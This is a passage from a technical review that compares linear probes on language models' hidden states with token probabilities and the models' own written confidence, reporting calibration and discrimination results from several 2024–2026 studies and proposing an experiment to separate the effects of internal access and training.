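The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence for every judge on the first three sets, and worse for every judge on RewardBench. RewardBench is much easier. The judges were right on 88% of its pairs on average, compared with 66% on JudgeBench, so a judge that is always fairly confident looks well calibrated on RewardBench. The clearest case is the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had 84% accuracy and a stated-confidence ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench, but 55% accuracy and an ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench. With the same accuracy, a judge that stated a little over 80% confidence every time would have about the same ECEs.

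Within the familiar data, the calibration gap between stated confidence and the probe was also larger where the model was less accurate. Qwen 32B was right on 96% of mathematics pairs, where the ECE was 0.036 for its stated confidence and 0.032 for the probe. It was right on 67% of coding pairs, where the ECE was 0.233 for its stated confidence and 0.038 for the probe.

Two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, gave similar results. For Llama 4 Scout, the probe was better calibrated than stated confidence on everything except RewardBench, where the two measures of calibration gave conflicting results. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was better calibrated on the familiar data, about equal on JudgeBench (0.126 against 0.127) and much worse on RewardBench (0.192 against 0.019).

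#### A small lead in discrimination

The probes were much less impressive at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Radharapu and colleagues measured this on JudgeBench for seven of the judges. The average AUROC was 0.616 for the probes and 0.604 for stated confidence. The probe scored higher for six of the seven judges, but usually by less than 0.02. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, both methods were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 for the probe and 0.47 for stated confidence.

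Most of the probes' advantage was therefore in calibration, and only the probes were trained on labelled verdicts. The experiment doesn't show how well the judges' written percentages would have done after recalibration on the same 4,000 examples.

Radharapu and colleagues prompted every judge to express any uncertainty in its reasoning before giving a verdict. The hidden state at the end of that reasoning can reflect phrases such as "I'm not sure", so the probes may partly have been detecting doubts that the judge had already written down. The researchers did this deliberately so that the probes could use both written and internal evidence of uncertainty.

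#### The choice of loss

The result also depended on the loss used to train the probe. With cross-entropy instead of the Brier score, the probes for the original Llama 70B and Qwen 32B were worse calibrated than stated confidence on all three sets where the Brier-trained probes had been better calibrated. For Llama 70B on JudgeBench, the ECE was 0.218 with cross-entropy, 0.062 with the Brier score in the same experiment, and 0.145 for stated confidence.

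Both losses are strictly proper, so overfitting is a likely reason for the difference. Each hidden state of Llama 70B has 8,192 numbers and there were only 4,000 training examples, so a linear probe can fit every training label. Training with cross-entropy then keeps pushing its probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The RewardBench results fit this explanation. The cross-entropy probe was better calibrated there (0.065 against 0.120), as an overconfident probe would be on easy questions.

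More complicated probes don't seem to help. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that two-layer probes performed no differently from linear ones, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) got its best results from linear probes.

### Probes and token probabilities

Stated confidence is easy to beat on small models, so it is useful to know whether probes also beat the token probabilities available from any open model. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) made this comparison in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes on nearly 100,000 labelled multiple-choice questions and tested them on about 14,000 exam questions from MMLU.

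| Model | AUROC, probability of the chosen option | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 |

Only Qwen3-8B gained much, and its token probabilities were unusually poor to begin with. Dakhmouche and colleagues also developed a more complex method that models how each layer changes the hidden state, but it was at most slightly better than the plain probe.

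The gains were larger and more consistent on trivia questions with free-text answers. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for P(True). This fits the earlier point that token probabilities work best when the answer is a single letter.

### Written ratings

A judge can also rate a single reply, for example from 1 to 10. Ratings describe a reply's quality rather than its chance of being right, but like stated confidence, they are usually one of a few high numbers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal readouts give better ratings.

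In a first test of the written ratings, twelve judge models rated each reply ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Even the most consistent judges gave their own most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40% to 50% of the time. Ties were also common. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave both replies the same rating in 43% of pairs. It rated GPT-4's preferred reply higher in 50% of pairs and lower in 7%.

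Girrbach and colleagues compared the written ratings with three internal readouts. The first is a weighted rating, the sum of each possible rating multiplied by its token probability. Suppose a judge gives the ratings 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for one reply, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for another. Picking the most probable token gives both replies an 8, but their weighted ratings are 7.9 and 8.3. The second readout is the probability of "yes" when the judge is asked whether the reply is good. The third is a linear probe trained on pairs of better and worse replies.

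In the next table, the first number in each cell is the share of pairs in which the better reply got the higher rating, averaged over ten benchmarks. Ties in the written ratings were broken at random. The second number is the correlation with reference ratings from people or GPT-4, averaged over the available benchmarks.

| Judge | Written, 1 to 10 | Weighted | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
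| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.80 / 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.29 | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.78 / 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.53 | Not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.52 | Not tested |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 / 0.36 | Failed | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 0.40 |

Weighted ratings beat written ones on all ten pairwise benchmarks for Phi-4, Llama and Selene. The weighting uses no labels, so the gain on these three judges came entirely from reading the token probabilities instead of the text. The method failed on Qwen3-14B, whose token probabilities for ratings were misleading, and on Prometheus, which was fine-tuned for judging and didn't follow the new prompt.

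The probes worked on all three models they were tried on, including the two where weighted ratings had failed. But their results varied widely between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. For Qwen3-14B, the probe beat the written ratings on five of the ten benchmarks and did worse on the other five, again including RewardBench, where its accuracy was 0.74 against 0.82 for the written ratings.

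The written numbers correlated with reference ratings as well as the weighted ones did, and usually better than the probes' outputs. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training the probes to separate better replies from worse ones pushed their outputs towards the ends of the scale. That would lower a correlation that depends on the size of the numbers, even if the probes ranked the replies correctly.

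A test that used only the order of the replies supports this. It compared rankings of 22 replies to each of 1,000 prompts with GPT-5 mini's rankings. The probe's rank correlation was higher than that of written ratings for all three models, with 0.46 versus 0.40 for Qwen3-14B, 0.43 versus 0.38 for Phi-4, and 0.36 versus 0.25 for Prometheus. The probes had been trained on prompts from the same collection, which probably raised their correlations.

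The probes in the table were trained on pairs that GPT-4 had helped to label. A second set was trained on pairs in which a strong model had written one reply and a weak model the other, and neither reply had been judged. On the pairwise benchmarks, the two sets' average accuracies were within about a percentage point of each other. Rough labels that cost almost nothing may therefore be enough to train a probe for this kind of comparison.

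### Three signals on the same questions

The judge experiments trained only the probes on the outcomes. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) treated the methods more equally in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions, and set aside a fifth of the questions for calibration.

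For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which were converted to probabilities and recalibrated. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. It was trained to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree in meaning, without using labels for which answers were right. The third signal was the actual agreement among the ten samples.

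All three signals were available for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of these correctly.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence and the probe tied on ECE, and agreement was clearly the worst. The order was reversed on Brier score. A constant forecast of 28% would have a Brier score of 0.202, so the stated labels contained some information, but the probe led entirely because it separated right answers from wrong ones better. After recalibration, stated confidence never exceeded 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, which kept its calibration error low but made it less informative.

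This result is nearly the opposite of the one on JudgeBench, where the probes had much better calibration but only slightly better discrimination. Recalibration explains the difference in calibration. The difference in discrimination may depend on the models, which were small here and are especially bad at stating their confidence.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence depended heavily on the format. The correlation between the five labels and a number from 0 to 100 was 0.13. In a third format, the model could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. Under this scoring, answering gives a better expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had written a confidence of 90 or more. The result of comparing a probe with stated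 confidence therefore depends partly on the prompt used to ask for that confidence.

### Models that reason first

Reasoning models write a long text before they answer, which gives a probe many more hidden states to use. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied models that forecast real events from news articles. The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis trained from Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning.

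Their probes combine the hidden states from the whole reasoning text instead of using one token's state. The simplest version averages them. Another learns how much weight to give each token, and a third measures which directions in the hidden states tend to vary together. The label was whether the forecast turned out to be right. The probes had a much lower ECE than the model's stated confidence.

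The researchers repeated the test on two frozen models, GLM-4.7-Flash and the larger, 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. They trained the probes on 11,835 forecasts about 3,945 questions and tested them on 2,960 other questions. The probes had much lower calibration error than stated confidence on both models, so the advantage isn't limited to small ones.

A probe on reasoning text could pick up a probability that the model had already written there. Sarfati and colleagues cut the text off before the final answer and also examined forecasts without such leaks. Removing forecasts with a probability in the middle of the reasoning left 1,747 for GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.7-Flash, removing those that gave away the answer left only 423 usable forecasts, so there is less evidence for that model.

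Another experiment gives better evidence that the probes use information the reasoning text leaves out. The researchers removed an article from the prompt and measured how much the forecast changed. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect, the reasoning text didn't reflect the change. The change in the forecast had a correlation of 0.22 with the change in the reasoning and 0.57 with the change in the probes' activations. The probes predicted the direction of the forecast change in 84% of cases.

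Most of the model's forecasts also seem to be set early. When the researchers forced it to answer before reasoning, a single pass usually recovered the answer and confidence it gave after reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy only slightly.

### Jev against 19 language models

All these experiments compare a probe with the stated confidence of the same model. A company choosing between products would instead compare two different models, a decision model and a chatbot. Ibrahim and Zaki made that comparison, and their results are the strongest evidence against assuming that a returned probability is better than a written one.

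Ibrahim and Zaki used 18 annotation tasks from the social sciences, with 7,977 texts in all. The tasks included recognising emotions, humour, hate speech, political ideology and politeness. Jev received each question with its list of options. The 19 language models, which included versions of GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini and Llama, received the same instructions plus a line asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. None of their vendors' interfaces returned usable token probabilities. No system was trained on the tasks for the test. Ibrahim and Zaki registered their hypotheses in advance and kept three tasks as a pilot, so the main results cover the other 15.

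#### Accuracy

Jev was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks, and the gap was statistically significant on 12. Its median F1 score was 58.1 out of 100, and the median gap to the best model was 11.6 points. The comparison favors the language models, because Ibrahim and Zaki chose the best of 19 separately for each task, using the same texts used for the comparison. Jev's median score was still higher than those of five of the 19. Processing all the texts cost $0.21 with Jev and $48.50 with Claude Opus 5.

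#### Calibration

They had predicted that Jev would be better calibrated than all 19 language models. It was better calibrated than 16 of them but worse than three Claude models. The next table shows some of the results, as medians over the 15 tasks.

| Model | ECE | ECE, equally full bins | ECE after temperature scaling | Area under coverage–accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.783 |
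| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.796 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.090 | 0.766 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.121 | 0.775 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 0.209 | 0.132 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 0.236 | 0.076 | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.127 | 0.759 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.312 | 0.334 | 0.060 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.133 | 0.708 |

Opus 5's lead over Jev is large but uncertain. The 95% intervals for the two medians, 0.046 to 0.137 and 0.108 to 0.233, overlap.

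Part of the Claude models' lead also depends on how the answers are binned. The main measure uses 15 bins of equal width. A model that writes only a few round numbers fills only a few of these bins, and chance errors largely average out within each. Bins with equal numbers of answers remove that advantage, leaving Sonnet 5 and Jev practically tied and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still ahead.

The fourth column may matter most to anyone with some labelled data. Ibrahim and Zaki fitted one temperature per model on the three pilot tasks, about 1,400 texts, and applied it to the other 15 tasks. This lowered Jev's ECE to 0.121, but 15 of the 19 language models then had a lower ECE. The one-parameter correction thus removed Jev's advantage over most models' stated confidence, even though the labels came from different tasks.

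A low ECE after this correction can be misleading. Llama 4 Scout has the lowest ECE in the table, but its temperature of 8.4 turns a stated 90% into 57% and a stated 95% into 59%, so nearly all of its confident answers end up with almost the same probability.

The last column is less affected by this problem. It comes from sorting a model's answers by confidence, computing the accuracy of the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and averaging the results. A model scores higher if it is more accurate, better at identifying its right answers, or both. Jev scored higher than 15 of the 19 language models, although many of them were more accurate overall, so its confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones quite well. The Brier scores aren't comparable, because Jev's appear to cover all the options while the language models' cover only the chosen answer.

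#### Where both sides failed

Jev's best task was identifying features of Indian English, where Ibrahim and Zaki had expected its calibration to be unusually poor. Its ECE was 0.063, compared with 0.265 for the best stated confidence. It was right on 71% of the texts, and no language model was right on more than 46%.

Jev's worst result was on rating empathy in peer-support conversations. It gave 78% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 38% of those were right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.538, and the three best-calibrated Claude models did only slightly better, with errors between 0.514 and 0.532. Reading probabilities directly and asking for them in words produced similarly large errors, so the difficulty probably lies in the task or its labels.

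The dataset includes five annotators' separate scores for politeness. Ibrahim and Zaki checked whether Jev and five language models were less confident about texts the annotators disagreed about. None of them were, and the correlations between confidence and disagreement were all between 0.03 and 0.14, so if anything the models were slightly more confident when people disagreed.

#### Open decision models

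Ibrahim and Zaki later added 11 open systems. One of them, SemIf, uses the probabilities that an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B assigns to the option letters, so it shows what a frozen model can do without a head or further training. SemIf had the best median F1 score of the open systems, at 55.0. Its ECE of 0.217 was better than that of nine of the 19 language models, although it could run only 13 of the 15 tasks.

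Some trained systems had much lower calibration error. Decider-0.8b, a fine-tuned model with 0.8 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.081, close to those of the best Claude models. But its F1 score was only 47.6 and its area under the coverage–accuracy curve was 0.590, far below Jev's.

Users also need to check how a decision model's "confidence" is calculated. Von, one of the open systems, returns the gap between its two highest probabilities as its "confidence". Ibrahim and Zaki measured an ECE of 0.301 for Von using this gap and 0.081 using the highest probability.

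### Which side won

The table collects the main comparisons. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for the other measures.

| Comparison | Measure | Internal readout | Written number | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges on familiar correctness data (Radharapu and colleagues) | ECE | 0.042 | 0.134 | Probe |
| Judges on new, hard pairs | ECE | 0.085 | 0.162 | Probe |
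| Judges on new, easy pairs | ECE | 0.129 | 0.040 | Stated confidence |
| Judges separating right from wrong verdicts on new, hard pairs | AUROC | 0.616 | 0.604 | Probe, narrowly |
| Phi-4 choosing the better reply (Girrbach and colleagues) | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | Weighted rating and probe |
| Phi-4 matching reference ratings | Correlation | 0.46 (probe), 0.59 (weighted) | 0.59 | Written and weighted ratings tied |
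| Small models, recalibrated (Ghosh and colleagues) | ECE | 0.034 | 0.033 | Tied |
| The same models and questions | Brier score | 0.152 | 0.171 | Probe |
| Forecasts by an 8B reasoning model (Sarfati and colleagues) | ECE | Lower | Higher | Probe |
| Jev against 16 language models (Ibrahim and Zaki) | ECE | 0.157 | 0.167 to 0.333 | Jev |
| Jev against three Claude models | ECE | 0.157 | 0.066 to 0.075 | Stated confidence |
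| Jev against all 19, one temperature each | ECE | 0.121 | 0.060 to 0.137 | Stated confidence of 15 models |

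## Is it the internal access or the training?

In most published comparisons, the probe was trained on labelled outcomes and the model that states its confidence wasn't. If the probe does better, the reason could therefore be its access to the hidden states or its training.

### The case for internal access

A model computes its written number from its hidden states, so the number can't contain information about the answer that they lack. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that if one forecaster knows everything another knows, and both make the best possible use of what they know, the first can't have a worse expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule. The scores are equal only if the two always give the same forecast.

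For the Brier score, the size of the advantage has a simple formula. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. Let $q$ be the chance that it's right given the hidden state, and $r$ the chance given only the written number. Then

$$E(y-r)^2 - E(y-q)^2 = E(q-r)^2$$

Suppose a model writes 90% confidence on every ticket. It routes half the tickets correctly 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, and its hidden states distinguish the two kinds. With only the written number, the best prediction is the average accuracy, 80%, for every ticket, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. With the hidden states, the best prediction is 95% for one kind and 65% for the other, which gives 0.1375. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of 0.15, the distance between each kind's accuracy and the average.

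### Where the argument fails

The theorem compares the best possible forecasts, and a real head may be far from the best. Learning how to use 4,096 numbers takes many more labels than correcting one. Sudjianto and Burakov's formula for a linear model's extra error, $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$, gives a rough estimate. With $d$ = 4,096 inputs, a noise variance of 0.1375 and 10,000 labelled tickets, the extra error is about 0.095, four times the improvement the hidden states could provide. With 100,000 tickets it falls to 0.006. Developers can reduce this error by penalising large weights, but recalibrating a single number adds almost none even without a penalty.

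Labels alone may not be enough if the head is too simple. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues beat their baselines with 1,000 graded examples, but found that good performance required training through the model's features, which they did with low-rank adapters. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the general reason. An encrypted message contains an opponent's plans, but only a reader who can decrypt it can use them, so computation can create usable information. A language model's later layers can likewise make information usable to a probe. If answers tend to be right when two internal signals agree, a linear probe can't detect the agreement from the signals themselves, but later layers could compute it and use it in the model's stated confidence.

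The relation between hidden states and correctness can also change with the data. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a head together with a 52-billion-parameter model. After training only on trivia, the head had an AUROC of 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training data raised this to 0.853. The trivia-trained head gave nearly every passage a low probability, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always giving 50%.

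Finally, a probe at the end of the question misses any reasoning the model writes before it states its confidence. How much this matters depends on the task. In forecasting, Sarfati and colleagues found that probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as their chosen probe near the end of the reasoning. A long calculation can go wrong at any step, so an early probe would probably perform worse than a late one.

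### Two differences at once

The known studies fall into four groups, depending on where the probability comes from and whether anyone trained it on outcomes.

| | Not trained on outcomes | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Token probabilities (Terranova and colleagues); FunDM's label-free head | Probes (Radharapu and colleagues, Dakhmouche and colleagues, Sarfati and colleagues) |
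| Written | Ordinary stated confidence (Dai and Wang, Tian and colleagues) | ConfTuner (Li and colleagues); RLCR (Damani and colleagues) |

Studies usually compare a trained probe, which reads the model's internal states, with a confidence number that the model writes without being trained to do so. These methods differ in both internal access and training, so isolating the effect of one requires a comparison that holds the other fixed.

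Without training, internal access has no reliable advantage over stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues found token probabilities better calibrated than stated confidence, while Tian and colleagues found the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which does better can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers are the same. There is also little evidence for untrained internal readouts outside multiple-choice questions.

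Many studies fall in the trained column, but few train both a probe and stated confidence on the same model. Apart from GPT-3 in 2022, the models trained to state their confidence have also been small, mostly with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

Recalibration falls between the two columns because it uses labels, but only to fit one or two numbers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) applied the same recalibration to six confidence signals. A linear probe had the best Brier score, 0.184, but a signal computed from the model's outputs scored 0.187. The worst signal scored 0.198, and a more complex probe was almost as bad at 0.196.

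Two of Sarfati and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the probe's lead shrinks when the model has been trained on outcomes. In forecasting, the probes' AUROC was about 0.1 higher than that of stated confidence on two general-purpose GLM models. On Eternis's 8-billion-parameter forecaster, both had an AUROC of 0.76, although the probe still had a lower expected calibration error (0.044 against 0.093). The models and prompts differed between the two experiments, so training may not be the only reason for the smaller lead.

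The other, better-controlled experiment tested Qwen3-8B before and after DCPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model's stated confidence along with its answers. The researchers trained probes on 3,999 mathematics questions and tested them on 580 responses to competition problems. Before DCPO, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the response's token probabilities, the best alternative. After DCPO, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865, so the gap shrank by more than half. The model's stated confidence then had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

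### All four cells on one model

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, come closest to filling the whole table with one model. They gave Qwen3-14B factual questions, let it reason in text, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before its answer, using labels from 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They also used ConfTuner to train the model's written confidence, also on TriviaQA. They then tested on new questions from three other datasets.

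| Method | Source | Use of outcomes | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Written | None | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Average token probability of the answer | Internal | None | 0.251 | 0.695 |
| Recalibrated stated confidence | Written | Recalibration only | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| ConfTuner | Written | Training | 0.048 | 0.125 |
| Linear probe | Internal | Training | 0.015 | 0.056 |

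Internal access without training performed worst of the five methods. On new questions, training the model's stated confidence closed 86% of the gap between ordinary stated confidence and the probe. Both methods improved discrimination by similar amounts. ConfTuner, which trains stated confidence, raised the average AUROC on the three new datasets from 0.715 to 0.815. On one of those datasets, the probe's AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence. On another, it was 0.826, compared with 0.705.

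Training therefore seems to explain most of the probe's advantage here, but the comparison isn't fully matched. ConfTuner changes the model's weights, uses a different loss and produces its confidence score after the answer, while the probe reads a hidden state before the answer. The comparison also includes only one ConfTuner run.

Xi and colleagues then taught a model to write the probe's estimates. They sampled responses from Qwen3-14B, replaced the confidence in each one with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses. On multiple-choice exam questions, the fine-tuned model's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.854 and an ECE of 0.023, compared with 0.857 and 0.030 for the probe. On harder questions from another dataset, the written confidence was better than the probe on both measures. These results suggest that a model can learn to express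 in text everything this probe extracts.

The hidden states were still useful during training. Another copy of the model learned from the share of sampled answers that were right for each question. It did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.109, even though those shares were closer to the model's true accuracy than the probe's scores were. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores vary only with things the model represents, so the model can learn to reproduce them. The shares also vary for reasons its hidden states don't reflect, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question.

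### The model's own state or the question's difficulty

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting anything specific to that model. Hidden states contain information about the question, and questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's for the same question. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Over the full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage. The models had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's errors also predicted most of another's.

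On the factual questions where the results differed, a model's own states did slightly better, closing about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. They had no advantage on the mathematics questions where the results differed.

Similar tests have found equally small effects. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned two 12-billion-parameter models to predict their own and each other's successes. The first model predicted its own successes better than the second did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but both predicted the second model's successes equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B in the same way. When given the answers as well as the questions, Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did.

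Simple features of the question can also provide much of a probe's predictive accuracy. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline, a gain within the experiment's noise. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a gain of about 0.05 in AUROC over a baseline that included features of the question.

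Probes detect more than question difficulty. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, their probe had an AUROC of 0.650, which is better than chance but well below its results across questions. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than majority voting.

### Features of uncertainty and features of error

If hidden states contained a clear sign of error, separate from uncertainty, a probe could catch the model's confident mistakes. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number, or feature, tends to correspond to a recognisable pattern in the text.

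They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the four option probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread out. They kept the most confident quarter and the least confident quarter of answers, and made two comparisons:

- Features more active in uncertain right answers than in confident right answers indicate uncertainty.
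- Features more active in confident wrong answers than in confident right answers indicate error.

In Llama, 700 features passed only the first test, 255 passed only the second, and 102 passed both. Patel and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on each group to predict whether an answer was right. Three of the features that passed both tests, all from layer 18 of 32, had an AUROC of 0.787. The error-only features stayed near chance at every layer. Setting error-only features to zero one at a time changed accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points on average, so they seem to have little effect on the model's answers.

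The entropy of the option probabilities had an AUROC of 0.805, slightly better than the three features. It requires no labels, and its only disadvantage is that the model has to run all its layers. On these questions, a trained readout of the hidden states didn't improve discrimination beyond what token probabilities already provided.

The features did beat the model's own decisions about when to abstain. When the prompt included an "I don't know" option, Llama answered 91% of the questions and got 64% of those right. A classifier on the three features, set to answer 90% of the questions, got 66% of those right. When it answered only the 53% it rated most reliable, accuracy rose to 81%.

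The division of features into groups is less certain than these results. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. When they split the answers at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed error-only, and most of the others moved to the mixed group.

### Ten models that predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. For each model, they trained a linear probe with low-rank adapters to predict, before the model answered, the probability that the original model gave to the correct option.

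Before training, the models' written estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions, while the trained probes had a correlation of 0.73. This is the usual comparison between opposite corners of the table. Yax and colleagues note that both training and output format differ between the two, and they used the comparison only as a starting point for asking what the probes had learned.

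They compared the probes' predictions with accuracy and with consistency. For a question with $M$ options and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, consistency is

$$1 + \frac{\sum_j p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability, whether or not that option is correct.

In arithmetic, the test questions closely resembled the training questions, and Qwen3.5-9B's predictions followed its accuracy almost perfectly (correlation 0.99, against 0.84 for consistency). In medicine, where the test questions covered different specialities from the training questions, the predictions followed consistency more closely (0.94, against 0.81 for accuracy). Probes trained on arithmetic followed consistency instead when tested on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the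 prediction tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy.

These two patterns roughly match the two explanations for a probe's advantage. Predicting accuracy on familiar topics depends on labels, because the probe learns where this model tends to fail. Anyone with access to the model's own probabilities can compute consistency without labels. The probes also learned to track consistency first, and they still tracked it when the researchers moved them to the middle of the network, where they lost most of their ability to track accuracy. So the ability to track consistency, which carries over to new subjects, seems to come from access, though a developer still needs labels to know how often consistent answers are right.

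#### Why confident errors stay hidden

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if another option is. A probe that relies on consistency makes the same prediction in both cases.

Training with a proper loss doesn't correct this. If 90% of the answers a model gives consistently are right, the best prediction from consistency alone is 0.9 for all of them. The probe is then well calibrated, but one in ten of these answers is still a confident error that it can't distinguish from the correct ones. More labels help only if something else in the hidden states separates correct answers from errors, or if the new labels cover the topic where the model is wrong.

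Yax and colleagues suggest that models often have no internal signal that separates their errors from their correct answers. Language models learn from text that contains false statements, and a model may learn a common mistake the same way it learns a fact. The weak error-only features in Llama fit this explanation, as does a test in which Xi and colleagues asked each exam question with the options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer every time, all the confidence measures averaged between 0.65 and 0.89, with the probe at 0.67. Repeated sampling wouldn't expose such errors either.

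### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would change only the output channel and keep the model, answers, labels, loss and reading position the same. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also treats the written number as one possible output channel, and replaces it with a readout that training can adjust directly.

The model would first answer every question, and both methods would judge the same saved answers. The researchers would add a fixed prompt after each answer to request a confidence level. At the last token of that prompt, one version would apply a new linear head to the final hidden state, and the other would use the language-model head to write a level. Both versions would have adapters of the same size and train on the same labels for the same number of steps.

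Each level should be a single token, because otherwise part of the written number depends on a later hidden state. Using few levels does little harm, since with 21 levels from 0% to 100%, rounding adds at most 0.025², or about 0.0006, to the expected Brier score.

Matching the loss takes more care. If the model gives level $v_i$ a probability of $q_i$ and the average level is $m$, ConfTuner's loss is

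$$\sum_i q_i(y-v_i)^2 = (y-m)^2 + \sum_i q_i(v_i-m)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary Brier score of the average. The second penalises the model for spreading its probability over several levels, and a linear head has no equivalent term. Without this penalty, a model could put half its probability on 0% and half on 100%. The average would be a sensible 50%, but the written number would always be one of the extremes.

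The researchers could therefore train the written version with ConfTuner's loss and score both $m$ and the level it writes. A gap between those two scores would measure how much is lost in writing the level. A gap between the scores of the linear head and $m$ would show whether a new head extracts more than the language-model head, although the extra penalty could account for some of that gap.

The test should also include both methods before training, a classifier that uses another model's hidden states, and questions on new subjects. If internal access is the main cause, the linear head should beat the written number when both are trained on the same labels, probably by more as the number of labels grows. If training is the main cause, the two should roughly tie. If the classifier using another model's hidden states does just as well as the linear head, then the linear head beating the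 written number wouldn't show that the model's own hidden states contain information about its errors that another model's don't.

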